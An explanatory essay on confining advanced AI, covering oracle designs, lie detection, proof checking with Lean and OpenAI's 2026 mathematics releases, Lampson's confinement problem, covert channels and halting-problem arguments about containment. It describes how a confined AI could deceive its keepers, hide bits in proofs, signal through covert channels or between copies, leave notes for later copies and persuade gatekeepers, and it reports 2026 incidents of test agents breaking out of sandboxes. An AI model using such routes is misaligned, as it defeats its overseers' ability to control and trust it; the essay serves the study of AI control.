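An oracle AI can pick one molecule out of a list of about a million by giving twenty yes-or-no answers. If chemists drew up the list, they already know what every entry is, and the oracle can only point to one. Nobody can list every possible one-megabyte design, so the oracle has to write the design itself, and the people confining it have to work out what they have received.

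A bandwidth limit stops an oracle from giving people long, complicated blueprints, but Armstrong acknowledged that the oracle could still influence them through the content of its short answers.

### Bits measure neither value nor harm

A single bit can be very valuable or very damaging, depending on what people do with it, while the eight million bits in a megabyte of random digits are useless and harmless.

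Suppose a volcano near a city begins to rumble, and scientists put the chance of a major eruption this month at 10 per cent. Evacuating the city costs $100 million and prevents all the damage. An eruption without an evacuation costs $2 billion. Without more information, the city should evacuate, because staying has an expected cost of $200 million. Before deciding, it asks an oracle whether the volcano will erupt, and acts on the answer.

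| The city's adviser | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| None, so the city evacuates | $100 million |
| An oracle that is always right | $10 million |
| An oracle that is always wrong | $290 million |
| An oracle that always says "no eruption" | $200 million |

The honest oracle saves $90 million and the perfectly dishonest one costs an extra $190 million, although each gives only a one-bit answer. If the city and all the costs were ten times as large, these amounts would also be ten times as large, but the answer would still be one bit.

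The oracle that always says "no eruption" is right nine times out of ten, but the city would do better to ignore it. Accuracy is a poor measure of harm when some mistakes do far more harm than others, and a hostile oracle could lie only when a mistake would do the most harm.

People benefit from a confined AI's answers by acting on them, and acting on a false answer harms them. The AI's keepers can avoid this harm by ignoring its answers to high-stakes questions, but those are the questions they wanted it to answer. To get more benefit for the same risk, they need a way to tell true answers from false ones.

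### Catching an oracle in a lie

Armstrong proposed testing a random sample of the oracle's answers. If the keepers ask only questions they could eventually solve themselves, they can work through a thousand of them and see how many of the oracle's answers are right. They must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it can't behave well only on the test questions.

If all thousand sampled answers are correct, the keepers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the oracle's answers are wrong. This is good evidence against frequent lying but weak evidence against one well-chosen lie. If the oracle has given a million answers, the sample has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing a single lie.

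Another of Armstrong's methods is to ask the same question of several different oracles that can't communicate with each other. A lie goes undetected only if they all tell it, and oracles with different goals probably won't. However, a yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any two oracles that lie will agree. The comparison works much better on open questions, which allow many different lies, but these also give each oracle the most room to manipulate its keepers. Armstrong had little faith in testing the AI by tempting it with something forbidden, because a superintelligence would recognise the trap.

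An oracle with no reason to lie would be better still. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and a co-author, 2017) describes a design that rewards the oracle only for answers nobody reads. After the oracle answers, a random process hides a few of its answers, and a machine later checks those against the truth and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle therefore gains nothing by influencing its readers, and its best policy is to answer every question as if nobody will see the reply.

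This approach would suit the volcano forecast, because the outcome will be known within a month whether or not anybody reads the forecast. It suits an aircraft design less well, because somebody has to read the design and build the aircraft to find out whether it works. It also requires an AI that pursues the reward its keepers chose, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

### Answers that anyone can check

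Some answers can be checked without trusting whoever produced them. Finding two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they work.

A formal proof has the same advantage. Its author writes the theorem and every step in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. If the checker works correctly and the basic assumptions are sound, it will reject any supposed proof of a false theorem, even one written by a deceptive superintelligence.

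Keepers could combine this with Yampolskiy's mindless relay. They would write the theorem themselves, let the oracle search for a proof, run the checker inside the confined system, and release only the word "proved". The oracle could withhold that one bit by pretending to fail, but it couldn't get "proved" released without a valid proof.

Mathematicians would usually want the proof too, because it explains why the theorem is true. But a proof can carry a hidden message. If it contains 1,000 places where either of two steps would work, the AI's choices can encode 1,000 bits, and the checker will accept every version. The keepers could have a simple program rewrite the proof in a standard form, though they would have to find every place where the AI had a choice.

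### OpenAI's October 2026 release

A recent release of mathematics tested this kind of checking on a large scale, although it was not a confinement experiment. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of results, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors.

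About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, that the company had published about half the results without full verification.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after releasing them, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the collection, but that figure counts only the problems OpenAI had dealt with by the day after publication. A sign error that breaks a proof is the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

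Without an automated checker, people have to check the work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which shared its model's attempts at ten research problems in February, acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. If an expert needed a week for each of the 722 manuscripts, reviewing them all would take almost 14 years of work. At three hours each, the 372 results represent about six and a half weeks of continuous computing.

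A Lean proof greatly reduces how much people must read to check a result. In August, OpenAI released ten results with a Lean version of each, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that people can confirm that the formal theorems match the claims by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Anyone can also run the proofs through an independent checker.

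### What a proof checker does not cover

Somebody still has to read those twelve statements, because Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its author says it means. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A person who forgets this can write a theorem that looks right but is about something else. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every bridge that weighs less than nothing can carry any load" is easy to prove because no such bridges exist.

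People who work with Lean take this problem seriously. TauCetiProject, a shared Lean project, has AI models review contributions and instructs them to look for mistranslated and empty statements. *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, asks the public to report and fix incorrect ones. Deceit is not the main worry in either case. But an oracle that wanted to deceive its keepers could choose a subtle mistranslation, so its keepers should write the theorem themselves, or at least not leave both the theorem and the proof to the oracle.

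A checker also does not test whether a result is new or important, or whether its author credited earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints about the academic rigour of the August results, which Lean had accepted. A proof can also pass a checker without anyone understanding it. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the October release. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the group did not endorse the proofs and held that people still need to understand and verify such arguments together.

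The larger problem with checking a confined AI's proofs is that a true theorem can still be harmful. A correct proof that a fast method breaks a widely used form of encryption would pass the checker, and people could then use the method to read private messages. Checking prevents the AI from deceiving its keepers about the theorem, but they still have to decide which questions are safe to ask.

Most of the answers people want from a superintelligence also can't be formally proved. Lean can confirm a calculation about a mathematical model of a drug, but only trials can show whether patients recover.

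### Drexler's narrow specialists

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed limiting what the AI knows rather than checking what it outputs. He assumed that AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, that nobody understands their inner workings or has solved the problem of controlling them, and that commercial pressure ensures people will use them.

"MDL" stands for minimum description length, which is roughly the size of the smallest program that can do a given job. Drexler's plan has five steps:

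1. Ask a powerful AI to write the smallest program it can that is still an excellent learner. The program must pass tests after it has been taught the relevant material.
2. Teach separate copies of this learner one subject each, using material that people have selected and audited.
3. Shrink each copy again, keeping only what its subject requires. It may even lose the ability to learn.
4. Start every task from the same saved copy, so that the specialist remembers nothing from earlier tasks.
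5. Connect specialists to handle larger problems, and have them exchange information only in fixed technical formats.

The first step works because storing facts makes a program larger. A learner can pick up English vocabulary later, so the smallest program leaves it out. The program can't deduce the vocabulary either, since logic doesn't determine whether the people outside speak English or Chinese. Drexler argued that plans directed at the outside world would also disappear, because they must contain many specific facts that a learner doesn't need.

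Measuring a program's size in bits is useful here because a small program has little room to hide information. But if the learner needs 0.9 megabytes and the keepers accept a program of one megabyte, the powerful AI that writes it could, if it wanted to, fill the spare space with 100,000 characters of notes about the keepers. Drexler proposed starting from a saved version of the AI that is not yet dangerous, so that the keepers never have to rely on a hostile AI to shrink the program. This works only if an AI becomes able to improve itself before it has the ability and motive to deceive, which Drexler stated as an assumption.

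Drexler and Armstrong seem to disagree about restricting an AI's input. Armstrong thought this would be less useful than restricting output, because a superintelligence could infer a lot from any question, and its keepers wouldn't know how much. Drexler agreed that the extent of such inferences can be extremely hard to judge for informal knowledge about the world, but thought the limits would sometimes be clear. Who is right probably depends on the subject. A problem about prime numbers contains almost no information about the people who ask it, unlike Yampolskiy's question about cancer drugs.

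Mathematics is the best case for both approaches because the questions reveal little and a machine can check the answers. Medicine is much worse on both counts. Engineering falls in between, and Drexler used it as his main example. His design separates the part that could influence people from the part that solves the problem. One component talks to the user and produces a purely technical description of the task. Other components, which know engineering but no human language, propose designs and test them in simulation.

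The mathematical model behind the October release was not a specialist of this kind, because it wrote its manuscripts in human language. Separating knowledge from ability is also harder when a system learns much of its ability from human writing.

Drexler hoped that his techniques would enlarge the range of recognisably safe uses, and that some of those uses would help people solve the problem of control. He did not claim that the techniques would ensure safety. Specialist systems that are harmless individually might be dangerous in combination, and he noted that designing a circuit and planning a strategy lie on the same continuum of reasoning from ends to means.

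### What companies deploy instead

Like an oracle, a chatbot receives text and returns text, and it can produce valuable work this way. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. But the chatbot lacks the restrictions that were meant to make an oracle safe. In August 2026, OpenAI described a programme to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its models. If each of them received ten replies of 400 characters a day, the models would send out 3.2 billion bits daily, and no gatekeeper would review them.

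Companies also sell agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as web browsers and code-running software to carry out multi-step tasks. The tools are worth paying for because they save a person from doing each step. If a program needs forty rounds of testing and correction, and a person spends three minutes per round copying the code out of a chat window, running it and reporting the errors, the job takes two hours of that person's time. An agent that can run the program itself saves those two hours. A customer who wants the AI to answer email or book a flight has to give it access to the mailbox or the network.

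Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that this commercial pressure would lead companies to abandon confinement before any superintelligence had to break out of it. Companies still test their systems in sandboxes, but the sandboxes can fail. According to ETV Bharat, an independent investigation of a July 2026 incident found that OpenAI agents had broken out of their sandbox during testing and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

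The incident is evidence against the sandbox OpenAI used, but not against a one-bit oracle, which would have had no tools to attack with. But nobody can test an agent while confining it that tightly, because testers have to let it run code against something to measure how well it uses tools. A test environment that resembles the internet gives the agent much of what it would need to attack the internet itself.

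## Where does the comparison with Lampson's program break down?

Yampolskiy based his AI Confinement Problem on Lampson's confinement problem, for which Lampson proposed three remedies. In masking, the caller determines what a confined program puts into its channels, and in enforcement, the supervisor makes sure the program complies. The third, less demanding remedy is to bound the capacity of the covert channels. Lampson had programs like the tax calculator in mind, and a confined AI differs from them in ways that affect whether these remedies work.

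| | Lampson's program | Confined AI | Effect on confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What confinement protects | The customer's data | Everyone the AI could affect | Harder |
| Who has to receive a message | A confederate who is watching for it | Any ordinary reader | Harder for answers, easier for covert channels |
| Who sets the limits | The customer, whose data are at stake | Keepers whom the answers may influence | Harder |
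| Where the motive comes from | The service's owner | Possibly the AI's own goals | Different |
| Memory between calls | None | As much as the keepers allow | Harder, unless they reset it |
| What flows in | The data the job needs | Often much of what people have written | Harder |

### Secrets and influence

Lampson's rules address only leaks, which in his sense must reveal something about the customer's data. He set aside the other way a service can harm its customer, by doing its job badly. If the tax calculator printed the same ruinous investment tip on every customer's return, it would leak nothing and satisfy all his rules.

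Harmful answers from an AI are usually bad work rather than leaks. If an oracle AI designs an aircraft with a hidden flaw, for example, no secret gets out. Writers on AI have therefore taken the term "confinement" from the problem of preventing leaks, which Lampson thought people could solve, and applied it largely to the problem of bad work, which he had set aside.

A cheated customer can use evidence of bad work to get some redress, but such evidence helps less against a superintelligence. Yampolskiy and Fox argue in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that an AI far more powerful than people could evade monitoring and resist punishment, so the threat of a penalty would not restrain it. If its keepers caught a wrong answer, they could still stop asking it questions.

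Masking is also hard to apply to the AI's answers. The tax calculator's customer can mask the bill by writing it herself, and she doesn't need to mask the answer. A confined AI's answer is the channel that most needs masking, but its keepers would have to write the answer themselves, and if they could do that, they would have no reason to ask the AI.

However, masking only requires the caller to determine the output, and she can sometimes do that without knowing what it is. Someone who asks for the prime factors of 8,051, smaller one first, has determined the answer, because only 83 and 97 are correct. If a simple program checks the multiplication and discards anything else, the AI can only give the right answer or none, so it controls a single bit, however long the numbers are. A correct answer might still do harm, for instance by breaking somebody's encryption, but the keepers can prevent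 that by not asking for factors that could be used that way.

Yampolskiy and Fox come close to this idea when they define a safe question as one with predefined options and an answer that a person could verify without the AI's help. Their example fits this definition less well, because a scientist who asks which of two cancer treatments to test first can't verify the advice until she has run at least one trial. The AI is therefore free to choose either option.

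### What a limit on bits still guarantees

For secrets, a limit on the total number of leaked bits gives a clear guarantee. If a spy has one guess at a random 256-bit key, ten leaked bits make a correct guess at most 1,024 times as likely, which still leaves the spy a negligible chance.

A similar guarantee holds for influence. Suppose an AI can send its keepers *k* bits in total. Now replace it with a device that tosses a coin for each bit, without telling the keepers. The chance that the coins match everything the AI would have sent is 1 in 2^*k*, so the device must cause any given disaster at least that fraction as often as the AI would. In other words,

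chance of disaster with the AI ≤ 2^*k* × chance of disaster with coin tosses.

If bits chosen by coin toss would lead to disaster once in a million times, letting the AI choose one bit raises the risk to at most two in a million, and letting it choose ten raises the risk to at most about one in a thousand. With twenty bits the limit is above 100 per cent and guarantees nothing, so an AI that settles twenty of a laboratory's decisions could be very dangerous. These limits hold even if the AI adapts each bit to the keepers' replies.

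The guarantee depends on how likely disaster would be if coin tosses chose the AI's answer. If the keepers will release the AI on a one-bit verdict of "benign", a coin would release it half the time, and the limit rises to 100 per cent. Bounded capacity therefore helps keepers who make sure that hardly any permitted answer could lead to disaster, but does little if they let a momentous decision depend on one answer. The limit also covers only the channels they know about.

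### Who has to be listening?

The leaks Lampson describes all need a receiver who knows what to look for. In the file-lock example, the owner's program has to run at the same time as the service, watch the right three files and follow the agreed steps. The supervisor can therefore stop a leak at either end.

An answer in plain English needs no such preparation, because the keeper who reads it is trying to understand it. This makes an AI's answers much harder to guard than the tax calculator's bill, where a few odd cents mean something only to the program's owner.

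Covert channels are less useful to a lone AI than to Lampson's program. The service's owner can decode the program's signals because he wrote it. If an AI signals in Morse code with its cooling fan, the signal has no effect unless somebody notices and decodes it. The AI would have to explain the code in an earlier answer or depend on somebody working it out.

Keepers lose this advantage when they run many copies of an AI, because each copy could be a confederate for the others. Copies with the same design may also arrive at the same signaling code without having agreed on one. Ten copies on shared hardware form 45 pairs in which the two copies could signal to each other, and a thousand form almost half a million.

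Enforcement works against these channels just as Lampson described. If the supervisor holds the machine's load steady and releases every answer at a fixed time, an observer learns nothing from either, whether the observer is a person or another copy of the AI. A laboratory worried about its AI can also give it a separate machine, which comes closer to the total isolation that Lampson called impractical.

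Yampolskiy and Fox object that complete physical isolation is impossible, because even the tiny electrical currents in the AI's hardware interact with the outside world. They add that an intelligence greater than ours might find a use for those currents. If nobody is there to receive a message, this is a weak argument that the AI could communicate. The currents might also affect something outside directly, but the paper gives no example.

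### A customer who decides for everyone else

The customer in Lampson's note decides how much leakage to accept, and the data that leak are her own. If she chooses a cheaper system that leaks a few bits, she bears the consequences herself. The keepers of an AI make the same choice on behalf of people who have not agreed to it.

Suppose a wider channel would earn a company $1 billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the gain. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would expect to profit from widening the channel, although the world would be worse off. Limiting the channel's capacity still works as a technical remedy, but someone other than the company has to set the limit.

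The AI's answers can also influence its keepers' judgement. The tax calculator could mislead its customer about her taxes, but nobody expects it to talk her into changing the rules of confinement. A gatekeeper faces that risk whenever she reads a persuasive AI's answers.

One response is to extend Lampson's transitivity rule to people. The rule requires any untrusted program that a confined program calls to be confined too, and a keeper who carries out an AI's instructions is in much the same position as a called program. The laboratory would then have to either trust her to resist the AI's influence or restrict what she can do after reading its answers. For example, it could bar her from changing the AI's limits or giving orders to the people who can.

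The laboratory can't apply the rule to everyone who receives the AI's information. If the AI helps design a drug, the information has to pass from the first reader to chemists, doctors and patients. If the laboratory had to trust or restrict all of them, the drug would never be used. At some point the laboratory has to decide that somebody can judge the AI's work safely, and that person faces the same problem as the gatekeeper.

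### Does it matter that an AI is intelligent?

The motive for spying belongs to the tax calculator's owner, who wants the data and writes a program to get them. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes the incentives to tamper and escape as emerging from the system's goals, so an AI might have a motive that nobody gave it. A customer can protect herself to some extent by buying only from reputable companies, but a reputable laboratory might still build an AI that wants to get out. This doesn't clearly make the problem harder, because an AI may have no such motive, while an owner who plants a spying program certainly does.

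The rules of confinement don't depend on motive. If the supervisor fully enforces masking, a cleverer program can't leak anything more through the channels that masking covers. Intelligence also doesn't increase a channel's capacity, because capacity is the rate that the best possible code can achieve.

A superintelligence therefore gains its advantage from whatever the rules don't cover. It may find channels the designers overlooked, and it can choose its permitted answers more skilfully. Yampolskiy and Fox similarly think that having trained safety engineers review each question would reduce the risk while an AI is less intelligent than humans, but that an AI above human level could outwit the reviewers. They call every boxing strategy a stopgap that may be useful until superhuman intelligence arrives.

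### Memory and planning

Lampson required a confined program to keep no information from one call to the next, and keepers can impose the same rule on an AI. If they restore the AI from the same saved copy before every question, it can't learn from failed attempts to persuade them or spend weeks winning over one member of staff. But they then have to explain the background every time, and lose whatever the AI would have learned from earlier work.

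A reset removes only the memory inside the machine. If the keepers quote an earlier answer in a new question, they restore part of the AI's memory. An AI that expected this could write its answer partly as a note to its next copy. One-bit answers leave almost no room for such a note, so limiting the channel's capacity makes resets more effective. Training a later version of the AI on records of earlier sessions would also undo the reset.

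The no-memory rule also doesn't limit how long a single call can last. A tax calculation that takes a second and a research project that takes a month each count as one call, and an AI can learn and plan a lot in a month. The keepers therefore need a time limit as well as a reset. A short limit would make planning harder, but it would also rule out the long projects they might most want the AI's help with.

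### The direction Lampson left open

Lampson paid some attention to what flows into a confined program. He wrote that a cautious customer would give the service access only to the items it needs. This protects her because a program can't leak data it never received. He had no reason to worry that the program might learn too much about people in general, as long as it couldn't pass on the customer's data.

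Later security systems deliberately let information flow inward. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, a program at the secret level may read unclassified files, and the Data Pump was built to carry messages up to a higher security level. Chalmers wanted to restrict this inward flow to keep an AI ignorant of its keepers.

In Goguen and Meseguer's terms, ordinary confinement requires that the confined program not interfere with outsiders. The strictest version of Chalmers's plan also requires that outsiders not interfere with the program. A system that met both requirements would be completely isolated, so its keepers couldn't ask it a question or read a reply.

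The three remedies all work to some extent on what flows in:

- **Masking** is easy, because the keepers write the questions. But they control only what the questions say, and the AI may infer much more from them.
- **Enforcement** can work in reverse. Lipner's virtual clocks were meant to stop an outside program from noticing when a secret program was busy. They could equally stop a confined AI from using timing to detect when its keepers are running other programs on the same machine.
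- **Bounded capacity** limits how much the AI learns, but it also rules out the long questions that a useful one-bit answer often needs.

None of this helps much with an AI that learned from human writing before anyone confined it.

### What carries over

Shared resources leak information from an AI just as they do from Lampson's program, so the techniques security engineers developed for dividing up or resetting shared hardware are equally relevant.

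Nobody can be sure of having listed every channel in an AI's surroundings either. *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy's article for the Institute of Art and Ideas, defines a covert channel as one that the designers neither intended to carry information nor anticipated. Under this definition, a complete list of covert channels is impossible, because a channel stops being covert once a designer lists it. Lampson's definition is more useful to engineers because it lets them keep measuring and slowing a covert channel after they have found it.

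An incomplete list of channels is also more dangerous when the confined program is an AI. Someone writing a spying program has to find a channel first, or at least write code that can search for one. An AI might look for channels while it runs and try ideas that its builders never considered.

Confining an AI, like confining Lampson's program, also requires trusting the supervisor. The AI's keepers have to trust the operating system, the hardware, and the staff who can change either. Under the transitivity rule, they must also trust or confine every other service the AI can use, so each tool they add gives them more to check.

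Several AI agents under test reached outside systems in 2026, and the laboratories' reports attribute this to ordinary faults rather than covert channels. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes its cases to a misconfiguration that left internet access open, and Anthropic later gave the same cause for a fourth. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes previously unknown flaws in a shared software service that had internet access. Because the agents had easier ways out, these incidents can't show whether a properly configured sandbox would have leaked through a slow covert channel.

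## Can it be proved that a superintelligence cannot be confined?

Chalmers called a leakproof singularity impossible but offered no proof. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people use "impossible" to mean either that somebody has proved the thing impossible from stated axioms or only that they can't see how to do it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) tries to supply a proof, using Alan Turing's 1936 result on the limits of computation.

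### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, because a program still running after a year might finish the next day.

A short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It will run forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is true. A procedure that solved the halting problem could therefore settle the conjecture by examining this program.

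Turing proved that no such procedure exists. A common version of the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose a program called Halt always says correctly whether a given program halts on a given input.
2. Use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes a program as its input and asks Halt what that program does when given its own text. If Halt answers "it halts", Contrary loops forever. If Halt answers "it runs forever", Contrary stops.
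3. Give Contrary its own text. If Halt predicts that Contrary will halt, it runs forever, and if Halt predicts that it will run forever, it halts.
4. Halt is wrong either way, so no program can do what Halt was supposed to do.

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no procedure answers every case correctly in finite time. Many cases can still be easy, such as whether a program that only prints "hello" ever halts.

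### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program that receives the state of the world as input and acts on the world through its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, which they call Harm, to decide whether running a program on an input will harm humans. Their proof that no general version of Harm exists has five steps:

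1. Suppose Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if that finishes, does something certain to harm humans.
3. Running *T* on *I* harms nobody, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether *T* halts on *I*.
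5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

If *T* is the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, anyone who could tell whether HaltHarm is dangerous would know whether the conjecture is true.

The third step of this argument against containment itself assumes that any computation is harmless while it is isolated. Alfonseca and colleagues say that *T* can't hurt anyone because a Turing machine, the abstract computer used in such proofs, "is isolated from the external world".

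### How far does the theorem reach?

The theorem concerns all programs, while a keeper usually has one particular system to confine. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes this its main objection. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers can prove properties of a particular program, especially if they write it to make such proofs easier.

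This reply is not quite complete, because the question can be undecidable even for a single program if that program runs whatever code it receives. Whether the program does harm then depends on the code, and no procedure can judge every possible input correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would be such a program. They say it must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and they quote Turing's observation that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber can do the same.

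But an AI that can run any program need not run them all, or give those it runs the power to hurt people. CSER points out that people have reasons for choosing what to work out, and that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. An AI could also run unfamiliar code in a sandbox, as a web browser does.

The halting problem is decidable for real computers because their memory is finite. A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2^*n* possible states. If it receives no new input, it must stop or return to an earlier state within 2^*n* steps, and if it returns to an earlier state, it will loop forever. This rarely helps in practice, since even 300 bits give about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) adds that checking a computer this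 way would take a much bigger computer, which would then need checking too.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver to show how hard even tiny programs are to predict. Among Turing machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. Alfonseca's team reported that the five-state record holder wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and that about 40 machines might still beat it because nobody had proved they run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases and verified with a proof checker that the record could not be beaten. With six states, the record had passed 10^36,534 steps by 2010. So people can solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, but the difficulty can grow extremely fast.

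In an earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the 2021 abstract they wrote "total containment" instead, and in the text they added that approximate methods might bring the error rate as close to zero as desired, but never to zero. The Max Planck Society headlined its press release about the paper *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, without any such qualification.

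A checker that misjudges one program in a million does well on programs picked at random. Relying on it could still be dangerous if an AI writes its own code, because the AI could search for a program the checker gets wrong.

### Confining a program without predicting it

Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who advises that when someone proves no method of a certain kind can solve a problem, we should look carefully at methods of other kinds. Alfonseca and colleagues rule out a procedure that separates harmful programs from harmless ones without ever making a mistake. Keepers can manage without such a procedure if they are willing to block some harmless programs.

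For example, the keepers could refuse to run any program they can't verify. A checker could approve a program only when it has a proof of safety and return "don't know" otherwise. If the proofs are sound, it never approves a dangerous program. It could reject HaltHarm because the code contains a harmful instruction, without determining whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. If the conjecture is true, the instruction would never run, so the keepers would have rejected a harmless program and lost very little. They would lose much more if the AI they wanted to use was also too complicated to verify.

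The people confining a program could also limit its running time. No method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, but anyone can find out whether a program finishes within a billion steps by running it for that long in isolation. The trial predicts later behaviour only if the program gets the same inputs again, and a strict limit rules out long projects.

Melo and colleagues propose that a separate program, the judge, examine each output before it leaves the system and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. The judge checks only what the AI has produced, so it doesn't have to predict what the AI will do on every possible input. This works for any AI that always finishes computing its answer. The guarantee can fail if the AI runs in a loop, as agents do, because the loop might never end. Melo and colleagues would restore it by forcing the whole system to stop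 after a fixed number of steps.

The published version of their paper is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). "Resolve" is accurate only in the mathematical sense, because everything a system does can in principle be checked if it always halts, but the check might take far too long. The preprint gives 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable limit. A million computers, each doing a billion steps per second, would take about 38 years to run that many. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining what the judge should accept, which is easy when the only permitted outputs are 0 and 1 but very hard when the output is the design of a new drug.

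Lampson's supervisor refuses forbidden requests whatever the program's code, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. It would stop HaltHarm at its last step if doing harm required access the program didn't have. Lampson could confine an arbitrary program because he accepted that some programs might not work under confinement. Alfonseca and colleagues, however, require the control strategy to let every harmless program act.

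The supervisor can't stop harm that comes from a permitted answer, as in the example of Alice. Such harm would be hard to predict even with a solution to the halting problem, because it depends on what people do with the answer.

Total isolation requires no judgement about the program, but Alfonseca and colleagues observe that putting a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, would mean giving up its enormous potential benefits. They also reject formal verification, mathematical proof that software behaves correctly, because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They think a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

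That may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness and doesn't follow from the theorem. Under Yampolskiy's 2012 protocol, keepers can restrict an AI's output without restricting its input, and engineers could verify the relay program without verifying the AI.

### Is advanced AI uncontrollable?

Yampolskiy acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs", but he makes the broader claim that people can't permanently control a superintelligence because no safe design for one is possible. He supports this claim with his own arguments and with quotations about limits in thirteen fields, from control theory to astronomy.

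One of Yampolskiy's arguments concerns an AI that follows orders literally and is ordered to "Disobey!" The AI can't obey without disobeying, so it fails to follow the order whatever it does. Yampolskiy concludes that complete control of this kind is impossible. The paradox shows that no machine can follow every order a person might give, but confinement doesn't require that, because an AI that replies "I can't carry out that order" is still confined.

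He also argues that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could do so accurately could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this shows that nobody could predict all of its decisions. A beginner at chess can't predict a champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win. Keepers can likewise predict that a relay built to pass on one binary digit will give them a 0 or a 1, without knowing which the AI will choose.

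Yampolskiy also discusses the objection that people design their AI systems and don't have to deal with arbitrary ones. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that we would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine from outer space, but that this is fortunately not the task. Yampolskiy agrees in theory but thinks we will probably face something like an arbitrary AI in practice. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference may attract 10,000 people, while its safety workshop attracts up to 100. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as other researchers, he estimates only a 9 per cent chance that the first general AI will have been designed for safety from the start.

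Conference attendance is a weak guide to who will build such a system or how carefully they will build it. The calculation also uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from the theorem, which concerns a procedure that must work for every program. A carelessly built AI is still a particular program. It may be too opaque for anyone to verify, but its operators can refuse to run it or limit what it can access.

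Much of the disagreement comes from how success is defined. Yampolskiy writes that for threats to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety", so any method that might fail is inadequate. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* sets a similar standard, defining complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. A proof that nobody can meet this standard doesn't show how risky a particular confinement arrangement is. Yampolskiy concludes more moderately that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

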